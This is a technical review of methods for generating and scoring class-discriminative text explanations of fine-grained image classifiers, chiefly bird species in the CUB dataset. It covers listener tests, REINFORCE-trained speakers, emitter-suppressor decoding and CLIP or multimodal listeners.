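# Class-discriminative text explanations of image classifiers and how to score them by class retrieval

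## What a class-discriminative explanation is, and what a listener test asks

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, but its output does not include reasons. Researchers have therefore paired classifiers with a second program, the speaker, which writes a sentence explaining why the picture belongs to the class. The sentence is class-discriminative if it fits that class better than the other classes under consideration. One way to test this is to give the sentence to a listener, a person or program that has not been told the class, and see which class the listener picks. Much of this work uses photographs of birds, because many species look alike and a few words about an eye or a bill can be enough to tell them apart.

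*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes three kinds of sentence using a photograph of a floating western grebe, a long-necked North American waterbird. A description depends only on the picture. The paper's example mentions "a large bird with a white neck and a black back" in the water, which is also true of the Laysan albatross, a seabird, pictured afloat beside the grebe. A definition depends only on the species. The one given for the western grebe, "yellow pointy beak, white neck and belly, and black back", would be the same for every picture of the species, including those where the belly is under water. An explanation must depend on both the picture and the species. The paper's example justifies the label with "a long white neck, pointy yellow beak and red eye", and the red eye rules out the albatross.

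A red eye does not rule out many other birds. eBird, an online bird-recording project, lists one for the western grebe, for the very similar Clark's grebe (on its *Clark's Grebe* page), and for the smaller horned grebe. According to All About Birds' *Western Grebe Similar Species Comparison*, the western differs from the Clark's in having a duller bill and a black cap that surrounds the eye, while the Clark's cap stops short of it. A sentence is therefore discriminative only against a particular list of alternatives, the candidate set, and the same words can pass against one list and fail against another.

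### The classifier, the birds and the sentences

*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) describes the usual classifier in two steps. An encoder *f* turns the picture *x* into a vector of numbers *z* = *f*(*x*), called the features. A classification head *g* then turns *z* into a score *g_c*(*z*), called a logit, for each class *c*. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. A classifier for 200 bird species therefore outputs 200 logits. It learns only from pictures and labels and doesn't process words, so a sentence explaining its prediction has to come from another program. A recurring difficulty is that this sentence may have nothing to do with the logits.

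Classification is fine-grained when the classes are subdivisions of one familiar category, such as species of bird or models of car, which look alike overall and differ in small parts. In *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) put multiple-choice questions about bird photographs to InternVL3, an open model that takes pictures and text and answers in text. Its accuracy fell steeply as the categories narrowed, from 99.76% when the options were broad groups such as birds and insects, to 90.75% when they were different genera, such as albatross and gull, and to 61.18% when they were species within one genus, such as the black-footed and the Laysan albatross. Specialised classifiers do far better, and the best one that Yu and colleagues cite names the right species out of 200 for 93.10% of pictures.

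Those pictures come from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset, or CUB, which most of the results about listener tests and bird explanations also rely on. *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, by Wah, Branson and colleagues, describes 11,788 photographs of 200 species, gathered from the photo site Flickr and filtered by crowd workers. Most species have about 60 pictures. Each picture comes with a box around the bird, the positions of 15 body parts and 312 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the belly is a given colour. Wah and colleagues warn that even expert bird watchers can barely distinguish some pairs of species, and their own first classifier reached 10.3% accuracy on the uncropped photographs. The classifier that Hendricks and colleagues set out to explain five years later reached 84%.

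Caltech, which hosts CUB, warns that some of the dataset's images also appear in ImageNet, a large general collection that developers commonly use to train encoders before adapting them. A network may therefore have already been trained on some of the test images, which could affect any accuracy figure.

CUB contains no sentences. Reed, Akata and colleagues (2016) added them in *Learning Deep Representations of Fine-Grained Visual Descriptions* for a different purpose, to train a system that matches pictures with text and can recognise species for which it has no training pictures. They paid crowd workers in the United States to write ten single-sentence descriptions of each picture, close to 118,000 in all. Each sentence had to contain at least ten words and describe only what the bird looks like. Workers could not use figures of speech or mention the background or what the bird was doing.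 They received three sample sentences and a labelled diagram of a bird's parts, so that they could describe parts whose names they might not know, such as the tarsus (the lower leg).

Reed and colleagues did not tell the workers the species, and they asked anyone who recognised it not to name it. Leaving out the names helps a tester because it keeps the answer out of the human descriptions. But workers who did not know the species could hardly aim for the features that set it apart. Hendricks and colleagues stress that nobody collected the descriptions as explanations. They note that a white bird with grey wings is a valid description of several species, and that not every worker mentions the bronzed cowbird's striking red eyes. Reed and colleagues found the descriptions almost always accurate, but conceded that it might sometimes take several of them to identify the species.

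Papers give different counts of sentences per picture. Hendricks and colleagues report five, as do Vedantam, Bengio and colleagues (2017) in *Context-aware Captions from Context-agnostic Supervision*. The people who collected the sentences report ten, as do Noble and Ilinykh (2023) in *Describe Me an Auklet*, who later worked with the same corpus. Ten is the more reliable figure for the full collection.

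Vedantam and colleagues also asked crowd workers to write sentences that distinguish one class from another. A worker saw, for example, one picture of a rufous hummingbird beside six pictures of ruby-throated hummingbirds, and had to describe the first bird so that nobody would confuse it with the others. After pairs that workers found too hard to tell apart were dropped, the dataset had five sentences for each of 3,161 combinations of picture, correct class and rival class. These sentences are much closer to what an explanation needs, but they cover only the rival classes that workers were shown.

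### Justification and introspection

An explanation such as "because it has a red eye" may tell a reader why the label suits the bird, or it may report what made the program choose the label. Hendricks and colleagues call the first justification and the second introspection. Their example of introspection is that the picture is a western grebe because "filter 2 has a high activation", a filter being one of the small pattern detectors inside a neural network. They built a justification system because they thought it might be more useful to people who know nothing about computer vision.

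It is a reasonable choice, but it does not reward their speaker for naming the feature that actually raised the grebe's score. The speaker receives the classifier's features and predicted label, but it learns to write sentences that resemble the human ones and are specific to the class. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) discusses generators that learn from explanations people wrote. It distinguishes plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. A generator trained this way can be expected to produce plausible text, but the text is not guaranteed to be faithful.

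Vedantam and colleagues want to explain to people the difference between two confusable species, and they say they are not interested in rationalising a classifier's decisions. Their version of justification is narrower than that of Hendricks and colleagues, because the sentence must show why the picture belongs to one class rather than a second, named one. A hobbyist comparing two similar warblers in a field guide needs this kind of justification, but it may mislead someone who wants to know whether the classifier will fail on next year's photographs, which requires introspection.

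### The listener test

In a listener test, the speaker receives a picture and its class and writes a text. The tester removes the class name and passes the text to a listener, who sees the candidate classes but neither the picture nor the answer. The listener ranks the candidates from best fit to worst, and the tester records the rank of the correct class. The mean rank is the average of these ranks over many texts, and the top-*k* accuracy is the share of texts for which the correct class is among the first *k*. A text that fits ten species equally well worsens the score because the listener can only guess among them.

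The idea is older than bird explanations and comes from the study of how people choose words to suit a listener. *Reasoning about Pragmatics with Neural Listeners and Speakers* (Andreas and Klein, 2016) presents it as a reference game with two pictures. Both players see both pictures, but only the speaker knows which is the target. The speaker writes a description, the listener chooses a picture, and both win if the choice is right. In the paper's example, the target is a cartoon scene with an owl. The speaker could truthfully write that the owl is wearing a hat or that it is sitting in a tree, but only the second description is likely to lead a human listener to the right scene, because the other scene has no tree. With human listeners, the paper's speaker won 81% of games, compared with 69% for an earlier method and 50% for random guessing.

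A person or a program can play either role, and the candidates can be classes instead of pictures. Noble and Ilinykh use a variant in which the listener first learns a new species from the speaker's text, without having seen a picture of it, and then sorts photographs. They call the result communicative success. All these versions are informative because the text is the only channel between the two sides, so the listener gets nothing that the speaker knows about the bird but doesn't write down.

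### Four properties of a text

A good text is fluent, discriminative, true of the picture and faithful to the classifier. These come apart more easily than one might expect.

Fluency is how well formed and human-like the text is, regardless of what it tells the listener. Noble and Ilinykh's speaker produced "a bird with wings", which is fluent but fits all 200 species. Andreas and Klein measured fluency separately from success in the game by showing people single sentences, without the pictures, and asking them to rate the language from 1 to 5.

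A listener's choices most directly test whether a text is discriminative, meaning that it fits one class better than the other candidates. A discriminative text need not be fluent. Andreas and Klein warn that a speaker optimized for a program listener might find strings of words that trigger the right choice but no longer resemble anything a person would write. A discriminative text can also be false. In an example from Vedantam and colleagues, the speaker must distinguish a picture of a black-throated blue warbler from a black-and-white warbler. Their method avoids "white belly", which both birds have, and produces "blue throat". This phrase steers a listener away from the black-and-white warbler, but the throat of a black-throated blue warbler is black.

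Image relevance is whether the text is true of the particular picture. Hendricks and colleagues print two photographs of downy woodpeckers with the same definition, which mentions "a red spot on its head", but only one of the birds has the spot. A listener who must name the species without seeing the photograph may find the red spot helpful both times, so the listener's choice will not reveal the error. Their description of a bronzed cowbird as "nearly all black with a short pointy bill" has the opposite problem. It is correct but a poor explanation, because plenty of other birds are black with short bills and the sentence leaves out the red eye.

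An explanation is faithful if it names what drove the classifier's output. Suppose a classifier recognises western grebes largely by the water around them. "Because it is on the water" would be a faithful explanation, but it wouldn't help a listener choose between a grebe and an albatross. "Because it has a red eye" would be fluent and true, and would help the listener rule out the albatross, but it would be unfaithful because the classifier didn't rely on the eye.

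Current research on text explanations addresses this last gap. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) argues that earlier methods describe what is visible in a picture instead of what drives the prediction. Yamauchi and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a brambling, a finch, with seeds in the lower part of the image. Two earlier methods explained the label with phrases such as "birdseed" and "feeding on ground", while theirs produced "orange mottled plumage". The plumage is more distinctive, but that alone doesn't make it the faithful explanation, since a classifier trained mostly on bramblings at feeders might well rely on the seed. Better evidence of faithfulness is that they selected the phrase by its estimated effect on the brambling logit.

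Models that produce an answer and an explanation together have the same problem. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edited the visual features that vision-language models cited in their explanations and found that the models' new answers and explanations frequently did not agree with the edited picture.

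## Generating text that separates one class from the others

The usual starting point for a speaker is an image captioner, a neural network trained on pictures that people have described. At each step, the captioner receives the picture and the words so far, and outputs a probability for every word that could come next. Training raises the probability of the word the human writer chose. It never requires the captioner to tell the picture apart from pictures of another class, so it gives no extra reward to words that rule out other classes.

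### Why captioners settle on safe phrases

Suppose three in ten people who describe a bronzed cowbird mention its red eye, and the other seven mention its bill. After the words "a black bird with a", a well-trained captioner will give the eye a probability of about 0.3 and the bill about 0.7. Captioners usually write the most probable words, so this one will always mention the bill and never the red eye, even though it correctly learned how often people mention each.

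Captions written by people are often vague. Kornblith, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding image captioning models toward more specific captions*, point out that people usually describe a German shepherd only as a dog. Training a captioner to imitate such captions does not teach it to be more precise.

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Unique and Informative Captioning of Images*, measured how strongly a captioner can favor common sentences. They took the five most frequent captions in COCO, a large set of captioned everyday photographs, and for each photograph kept only those that mentioned an object missing from it. For 73% of the photographs, a well-known captioner gave at least one of these false captions a higher probability than at least one of the photograph's human-written captions. The test is lenient, since one oddly worded human caption is enough for a photograph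 to count. But the paper's example shows a clear error, in which the captioner gave "a man holding a tennis racquet on a tennis court" a higher probability than the correct "a boy shows off his arm cast on his skateboard", whose words are rarer.

Some automatic scores for captions have the same bias. Wang and colleagues built a program that recognised only ten common kinds of object, such as people, trees and sky, and listed the ones it found. It scored 0.11 on SPICE, which compares the objects, attributes and relations in a caption with those in the picture. The captioner in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions* (Luo, Price and colleagues, 2018), which had an extra training term for telling images apart, scored 0.10.

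### The 2016 model

Hendricks and colleagues changed both the captioner's input and what its training rewards. The captioner receives 8,192 numbers computed from the image by a bird classifier already trained on the 200 CUB species, taken from the layer just before the class scores. Other captioners of the time used features from a network trained to recognise general object categories, a task that depends less on details such as the colour of a bird's eye.

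Two LSTMs, networks that process a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory of it, then generate the sentence. The first receives the previous word. The second receives the first one's output, the image features and a code for the classifier's predicted class, and outputs probabilities for the next word. The speaker draws a word from these probabilities, feeds it to the first LSTM and repeats until it draws an end-of-sentence marker.

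Hendricks and colleagues computed the class code by training a separate LSTM to write descriptions and averaging its internal state over the training sentences for each class. Two species that people describe in similar words should therefore get similar codes. The code helps when the picture is unclear. For example, if the image features don't show whether a red patch is an eye or an eyebrow, the species can settle it. The code can also add details that aren't in the picture. When Hendricks and colleagues supplied the label "painted bunting", a brightly multicoloured species, with photographs of a cliff swallow and a Baltimore oriole, the generated sentences mentioned colours missing from both photographs.

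Training minimises a loss with two parts. The first, the relevance loss, is the ordinary captioning objective:

L_R = −(1/N) Σₙ Σₜ log p(wₜ₊₁ | w₀, …, wₜ, I, C)

Here the *w*'s are the words of a human sentence, *I* is the picture, *C* is the class and *N* is the number of sentences in the training batch. The loss is small when the speaker gives the human words high probabilities. A word with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to a sentence's total, and a word with probability 0.01 adds 4.61. The paper omits the minus sign from the formula, but minimising that version would train the speaker to give the human words low probabilities.

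The relevance loss alone would leave the habit of safe phrases in place, so the second part of the loss rewards sentences that give away the class. Hendricks and colleagues trained another LSTM, the sentence classifier, to name the species from a human sentence without the picture. They then froze it, meaning that its weights stay fixed while the speaker learns. During training the speaker draws a sentence *s* of its own, and the sentence classifier computes *p*(*C* | *s*), the probability of the correct class given only that sentence. This probability is the reward *R*(*s*), and the total loss is

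L_R − λ E[R(s)]

where E stands for the average over the sentences that the speaker might draw and λ sets how much the reward counts.

The sentence classifier is in effect a listener inside the training loop. It identified the right species for only 22% of the human sentences held back from its training, compared with 0.5% for random guessing among 200 species. Hendricks and colleagues suspect that its accuracy is low because many of the sentences fit several species. A distinctive detail can make it very confident. In the conference version of their paper, it gives the red-winged blackbird a score of 0.99 on a sentence that mentions "a small red and yellow portion in its wing". But the sentence classifier never receives the picture, so only the relevance loss ties the sentence to what is visible.

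Freezing the listener also helps keep the speaker's text meaningful to people. If the two were trained together, they could develop a private code in which some odd phrase stood for the cardinal. *Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (2018) takes the same precaution with ordinary photographs. Its listener, a program that retrieves an image from a caption, is trained on human captions and then frozen.

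### The REINFORCE gradient

Neural networks learn by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change of the weights would most increase or decrease some quantity. The reward has no usable gradient of this kind, because drawing a word is a discrete choice. A tiny change in the weights either leaves the sentence as it was or swaps in a different word. REINFORCE, a standard method from reinforcement learning, gets round this by differentiating the probability of each sentence instead. The average reward is a sum over all possible sentences:

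E[R(s)] = Σₛ p(s) R(s)

The speaker's weights affect *p*(*s*) but not *R*(*s*), since the sentence classifier is frozen. The gradient is therefore

∇E[R(s)] = Σₛ R(s) ∇p(s)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇log p(s) = ∇p(s) / p(s), so ∇p(s) equals p(s) ∇log p(s). Putting this in gives

∇E[R(s)] = Σₛ p(s) R(s) ∇log p(s) = E[R(s) ∇log p(s)]

The right-hand side is an average over sentences sampled from the speaker, so a few samples are enough to estimate it. With one sample, the estimated gradient of the whole loss is ∇L_R − λR(s)∇log p(s), and training moves the weights in the opposite direction.

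Suppose the speaker samples two sentences for a bronzed cowbird. The first, "a black bird with a short bill", gets a reward of 0.02, and the second, "a black bird with a red eye", gets 0.60. If *g*₁ and *g*₂ are the directions that make the first and second sentences more probable, the estimated gradient of the average reward is (0.02*g*₁ + 0.60*g*₂)/2, or 0.01*g*₁ + 0.30*g*₂, so the second sentence gets thirty times the weight of the first.

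Both weights are positive, but if the speaker only ever writes these two sentences, their probabilities must sum to one and cannot both rise. If each sentence starts at 0.5 and the only adjustable number is the log-odds of the red-eye sentence, then *g*₂ is 0.5 and *g*₁ is −0.5, and the gradient is 0.30 × 0.5 − 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.145. Ignoring the relevance loss, with λ and the step size both at 1, one step raises the probability of the red-eye sentence from 50% to 53.6%.

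Hendricks and colleagues reward the sentence as a whole because distinctiveness often comes from a combination of words. "Black" and "red eye" together point to a bronzed cowbird more clearly than either does alone. However, this gives every word in a rewarded sentence the same credit, even filler. A sentence that the model never samples also cannot be rewarded, which favours words that are already common. This may partly explain the finding in *Switching to Discriminative Image Captioning by Relieving a Bottleneck of Reinforcement Learning* (Honda, Watanabe and Matsumoto, 2022) that captioners trained by reinforcement learning tend to use only frequent words and so produce generic captions. Reinforcement learning therefore does not make captions discriminative by itself, and much depends on the reward.

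Dropping the relevance loss would also be a mistake. Kornblith and colleagues list the scores of an earlier captioner whose only training reward came from CLIP, a network that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP could find the right COCO photograph from 42.5% of its captions, compared with 24.4% for a version whose reward also included CIDEr, which measures how much a caption's word sequences overlap with those in human reference captions and gives rare sequences more weight. But the captioner trained on CLIP alone had a CIDEr score of 11.2, compared with 124.6 for the other version.

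### Four comparison models

The full model adds the label and the reward. To separate their effects, Hendricks and colleagues trained four other models, each missing at least one part of the full model. The last column shows each model's text for the same photograph of a bronzed cowbird.

| Speaker | Picture | Label | Reward | "This is a bronzed cowbird because…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | no | yes | no | "black with blue on its wings and has a long pointy beak" |
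| Description | yes | no | no | "nearly all black with a short pointy bill" |
| Explanation-label | yes | yes | no | "nearly all black with bright orange eyes" |
| Explanation-discriminative | yes | no | yes | "a black bird with a red eye and a white beak" |
| Explanation (full model) | yes | yes | yes | "a black bird with a red eye and a pointy black beak" |

The red eye appears only in text from the two speakers trained with the reward. Their text also includes the white nape of a white-necked raven, where the description speaker's text has "a white spot". These examples are hand-picked, so they illustrate the effect but don't measure it. However, the full model also scored best on every metric in the paper.

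*InterpNET* (Barratt, 2017) left out the reward and gave the captioner all the internal activations of a small classification network. On METEOR, which counts words shared with the human sentences and accepts synonyms, the best version scored 37.9, against 29.2 for the model of Hendricks and colleagues. A version that received only the class probabilities scored 35.0, so much of this gain was available from the class alone. A version that received only the picture features scored 32.2. The paper's scores don't establish Barratt's claim that the sentences are also more class-specific, because they only measure similarity to human sentences for the same species.

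### Sampling many sentences and keeping the best

The 2016 speaker learns what generally sets a species apart from the other 199. Vedantam and colleagues point out that this can fail to separate it from one particular species. For example, a long beak distinguishes a hummingbird from most birds but not from another long-beaked hummingbird. Training a new speaker for every pair of species would be impractical, so two other methods make an ordinary captioner discriminative when it generates text.

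Andreas and Klein draw many captions and rerank them. Their captioner learned from descriptions of single scenes, and for each game it draws 100 captions of the target. A listener network, which learned by picking the described scene over a random one, then computes how likely it would be to choose the target after each caption. The program outputs the caption with the highest value of

p(caption | target)^λ × p(listener picks target | caption)^(1 − λ)

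Here a higher λ favours natural sentences over discriminative ones, the reverse of its effect in the 2016 loss. Andreas and Klein set it to 0.02. Even this small value matters, because the probability of a whole sentence is a product of many word probabilities and therefore tiny. Suppose a generic caption has a probability of one in a million and the listener gives the target image a probability of 0.5 after reading it, while a specific caption has a probability of one in a billion and raises the listener's probability to 0.95. At λ = 0.02 the captions score 0.38 and 0.63, so the specific one wins. At λ = 0.2 they score 0.036 and 0.015, so the generic one wins.

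With λ at 0.02, people rated the captions 4.8 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the plain captioner's. Reranking raised the share of games won with human listeners from the plain captioner's 64% to 81%. When the two scenes differed by a single object, it raised the share from 53% to 68%.

The main drawback of reranking is that it needs many samples, because it can find a good sentence only if the captioner has drawn one. On the development set, accuracy was 66% with one sample, 75% with ten, 83% with 100 and 85% with 1,000. Andreas and Klein tried to avoid repeated sampling by training a second captioner to imitate the reranked captions, but it reached only 69%, an insignificant gain over the plain captioner.

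### Choosing words against a named rival

Vedantam and colleagues do without a trained listener. For each new word they run the captioner twice on the same picture and the same words so far, once with the label of the target class and once with the label of the rival, which they call the distractor. The first run, the emitter, proposes words. The second, the suppressor, counts against words that would suit the rival as well. Each word's score is

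log p(word | target) − (1 − λ) log p(word | distractor)

The formula comes from a trade-off like that of Andreas and Klein. A sentence's score is λ log p(s | target), for being natural, plus (1 − λ) log [p(s | target) / p(s | distractor)], for fitting the target better than the distractor. The two weights on log p(s | target), λ and 1 − λ, add up to one, which leaves the formula above. Since the log-probability of a sentence is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, the program can apply the score while it writes, keeping the ten best unfinished sentences at each step, which isn't possible with a listener that can score only finished sentences.

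Suppose that for the earlier photograph of a black-throated blue warbler, with the black-and-white warbler as distractor, "white" has probability 0.5 under both labels, while "blue" has 0.2 under the target and 0.01 under the distractor. At λ = 0.5, without the logarithms, a word's score is its probability under the target divided by the square root of its probability under the distractor. "Blue" scores 0.2/√0.01 = 2.0, higher than "white" at 0.5/√0.5 = 0.71. At λ = 1 the suppressor has no effect, and "white" scores higher, 0.5 to 0.2.

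Very low values of λ can favor words that don't fit the sentence. At λ = 0, a word's score is the ratio of its probability under the target to its probability under the distractor, which is 1 for "white" and 20 for "blue". A word that hardly belongs in the sentence, with probability 0.001 under the target and 0.00001 under the distractor, then scores 100 and beats both. At λ = 0.5 it would score only 0.32. Vedantam and colleagues got broken sentences when they weighted discrimination too heavily, including one with "green green green". An unsuitable distractor has a similar effect. In tests on COCO, where the distractor was another photograph, choosing it at random for a picture of a motorcyclist produced a caption that began "Biker biker biker biker".

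With a sensible λ and a similar distractor, the details the program mentions depend on the distractor. For a Tennessee warbler, which has light green wings and a white eyebrow, the program mentioned the eyebrow when the distractor was the mourning warbler, another greenish bird, and the green when the distractor was the black-and-white warbler. The method relies on differences in the ordinary descriptions. If people describe two species in the same words, the emitter and the suppressor produce the same probabilities, and the method cannot distinguish the species.

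Vedantam and colleagues tested the method on CUB-Justify, their dataset of human-written sentences for 3,161 combinations of picture, target species and distractor species. The two species always came from the same group, defined by the last word of their common names. There were 37 groups, the largest being the warblers with 25 species. They chose λ on 1,070 combinations and tested on the other 2,091, scoring the output with CIDEr-D, a variant of CIDEr. The best version scored 18.5, compared with 12.3 for the same captioner when it ignored the distractor.

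In that best version, the suppressor received only the class labels, not the image. Giving it the image as well made no real difference (18.4, with a standard error of 0.2). When neither the suppressor nor the emitter received the image, the score fell to 16.1, and in one case the program described red on a green kingfisher's chest when the photographed bird had none.

Vedantam and colleagues also reranked samples from their captioner, as Andreas and Klein did. This scored 15.8 with ten samples, but with 100 it reached 18.8, matching the emitter-suppressor search. The search's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation. Reranking ten samples with a trained listener still scored below 18.8, which suggests that the shortage of good candidates was a bigger problem than how they were ranked.

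CIDEr-D measures how closely the generated text resembles what people wrote, without testing whether a listener can use it to choose. A test on pairs of similar COCO photographs gives better evidence that the method helps a listener. People picked the right photograph 89.0% of the time from the method's captions, compared with 74.6% from the plain captioner's. For pairs where the plain captioner wrote nearly the same sentence for both photographs, the figures were 74.1% and 52.5%.

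The two approaches to bird explanations can also work together. On CUB-Justify, the 2016 speaker scored 20.36 without any information about the distractor, higher than the 18.5 above. It had both stronger image features and the reward, so this comparison doesn't show which helped. Adding the suppressor raised its score to 21.52.

Kornblith and colleagues later applied almost the same subtraction to captions without using a distractor. They replaced the distractor's term with the captioner's own probabilities when it receives no picture, which are high for common phrases. Their score is γ log p(word | picture) − (γ − 1) log p(word), and dividing it by γ gives the formula of Vedantam and colleagues with λ = 1/γ. At γ = 2 (λ = 0.5), CLIP found the right COCO photograph from 44.6% of captions, up from 26.5%, while CIDEr fell from 126.1 to 78.6. CIDEr fell partly because it penalises captions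 for being more specific than the human ones. But at γ = 3 the captions were clearly less grammatical and contained repeated words.

### Multimodal models in 2025 and 2026

Models that take both images and text can attempt the same task from a written instruction. *Zero-Shot Fine-Grained Image Classification Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) instructs an open model, Qwen2.5-VL, to describe the main object briefly and to highlight "distinguishing features that help differentiate it from similar objects in its category", covering the texture, shape, colour and markings of its body parts. The prompt does not list these similar objects, so the model has to infer them. *Enhancing Visual Classification using Comparative Descriptors* (2024) and *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) name the confusable classes in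 the prompt, but their language models list features from the class names rather than from a particular picture. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses prompts to set up a full reference game, in which the speaker has all the candidate images and a word limit, and may not mention an image's position or file name.

Asking a model to explain its classifications can slightly reduce its accuracy. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four multimodal models a few labelled pictures from each of two to four classes and asked them to classify a new one. In one condition the models also had to list the smallest set of visible features that would support the choice, and in the strictest they had to state the class conditions in formal logic. Accuracy fell steadily as the explanations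 became more formal, from 93.8% with no explanation to 90.1% with logic. Each condition had 416 trials, so the drop was about 15 pictures. Another model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, rated how well each explanation separated the predicted class from the others, and its ratings agreed moderately with those of human raters. But it received both the picture and the predicted label, so its ratings don't show that someone could identify the class from the explanation alone.

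Other work finds that written reasoning can hurt or help fine-grained recognition, depending on how the model is trained. *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (2026) reports that prompting open models to reason before answering lowers their accuracy, and traces the loss mainly to the length of the reasoning. *Fine-R1* (2026) trains a model on worked chains of reasoning and then with reinforcement learning, and reports better recognition of similar subcategories. Its analysis suggests that training barely changed the model's visual features or its knowledge of the subcategories, but improved its use of that knowledge.

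*C2FT* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a model on groups of images that it finds hard to tell apart. After each pass through the training data, the method takes an image the model got wrong and looks for classes whose names resemble the wrong answer. From those classes it picks images for which the model finds the two labels almost equally likely, then trains the model on the whole group at once. Across six benchmarks, Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model, averaged 82.95% with this method, 3.87 points above ordinary fine-tuning. C2FT trains the model to output short answers such as class names, not descriptions, but it offers a more principled way to choose a speaker's distractors than matching the last word of a bird's name. When the groups had a fixed format, the model began to list several similar answers in one response, which made it more likely that one was right. He and colleagues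 stopped this by shuffling the images and mixing in single images.

Recent work has also returned to rewards from a listener. *CapRL* (2025) rewards a caption according to how well a text-only language model answers multiple-choice questions about the image from the caption alone. This favours complete and accurate captions, whether or not they distinguish the subject from similar ones.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, come closer to the 2016 method. Their speaker, the open model Molmo, describes one marked object in a photograph. A second copy of Molmo receives the unmarked photograph and the description, and points to the object it identifies. The speaker is trained with REINFORCE and rewarded if the point lands on the target. A penalty for diverging from the original model serves the same purpose as the relevance loss. Wright and Suhr also rescale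 the rewards in each batch to between −1 and 1, so that training makes unsuccessful descriptions less likely instead of only reinforcing them less. After this training, human listeners found the right object 86.0% of the time, up from 75.2%, but the average description grew from 15.4 to 18.1 words.

To get shorter text, they replaced the second Molmo with a listener that predicts where a person would look after each word, and rewarded words that bring the predicted gaze closer to the target. This shortened descriptions to 4.0 words, with success almost unchanged at 75.5%. A different gaze reward gave 80.0% success with 9.5 words. The 4.0 words and the 80.0% appear together in the paper's abstract, but they come from different speakers. Descriptions written by people had a higher success rate than any of the models' descriptions, at 92.5% with 3.4 words.

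The speaker that averaged 4.0 words relied mostly on position, as in "Bottom-left" for a bowl of sauce. Position works well for picking out a bowl when the listener also has the photograph, but it would not help a listener who has to name a species.

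## Choosing the listener and the classes it must choose between

The score in a listener test depends on the listener and the candidate classes as well as on the text. A poor score can mean that the text is vague, the listener is weak, or the candidates are nearly identical. A good score can come from candidates that are easy to tell apart.

### Listeners that know only the human sentences

The simplest listeners are trained only on sentences people wrote about each species. The sentence classifier that Hendricks and colleagues used as a reward is one of these. It needs hundreds of labelled sentences per species, which CUB can supply, and it learns only which words tend to go with which species. If no crowd worker wrote "malar stripe", a field-guide term for a line beside a bird's throat, the classifier can't use the phrase to identify a species. Hendricks and colleagues suggest adding field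 guides to the training text, but warn that matching the guides' vocabulary to the crowd workers' would be hard.

The classifier's scores are also biased in favor of any speaker trained to raise them. Hendricks and colleagues call the classifier an unfair metric for this reason. For their main results, they instead ranked the species by how closely a text's word sequences match the pooled human sentences for each one. That listener needs no training, but it compares only wording. It finds no overlap between "crimson iris" and "red eye", although they mean nearly the same thing, and it finds the whole phrase "red eye" in "no red eye". Its ranking is better evidence that a text resembles what people write about a species than that a reader could identify the species from it.

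Noble and Ilinykh's listener must learn about a new species from the speaker's text before classifying photographs, so it cannot rely on prior knowledge of that species. But a bad result may then be due to poor learning as much as to poor text.

### CLIP

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns a text into a vector of numbers and one that does the same for a picture. OpenAI trained them on 400 million pairs of pictures and texts, so that a text and its own picture get similar vectors and mismatched ones do not. In *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023) used CLIP as a listener in the standard way. They scored each candidate picture by the dot product of its vector and the text's vector (multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results), then chose the picture with the highest score. Exponentiating the scores and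 dividing by their sum turns them into probabilities, so scores of 3, 2 and 1 for three pictures become 67%, 24% and 9%. To rank species instead of single pictures, a tester can average a text's scores over several photographs of each species.

CLIP needs no further training for this, and its original training covered far more than birds. However, much of what it learned seems to be attached to names. In *Real Classification by Description*, Baron, Tankel and colleagues (2024) had language models describe each CUB species and used CLIP to find the species whose descriptions best fitted a photograph. This reverses the listener test, since the picture is the input and the texts are the candidates, but it uses the same scores. The largest CLIP model they tried was right for 62.6% of the pictures with species names alone and 64.0% with names and descriptions. When they kept the descriptions but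 replaced each name with "bird", accuracy fell to 19.8%, or to 3.6% with a terser style of description.

Two other papers found the same dependence on class names. In *PEEB* (2024), the accuracy of a CLIP-based classifier on CUB dropped from 53.78% to 7.66% when scientific names such as *Passerina ciris* replaced common ones such as painted bunting. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (2025) reports 88% accuracy on a set of pet photographs with breed names and 15% with descriptions only.

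Baron and colleagues also tested single features. For each feature, they paired a true statement, such as "a bird with red wings", with five false variants that changed the colour, shape or size. CLIP chose the true statement 33% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. For head shape, it was right only 2% of the time. A listener that recognises a bird's features this poorly could easily miss the detail that makes a sentence discriminative, and the tester would wrongly blame the sentence.

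### General multimodal models

A general multimodal model can act as a listener when given written instructions. GPT-4-vision, an early model of this kind, did far better than CLIP on the same bird features, averaging 72% for colour, 81% for shape and 74% for size. But GPT-4 had written the statements from the species names, so GPT-4-vision may have recognised some of the birds and relied on associations with the species that it shared with GPT-4, without identifying the feature in the photograph.

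Such background knowledge makes these models convenient listeners, because they can rank species from a list of names without pictures. It also makes them unlike most readers. A model that has learned from field guides might identify a bronzed cowbird from "red eye" and "black", while a beginner would need to look at pictures of several black birds.

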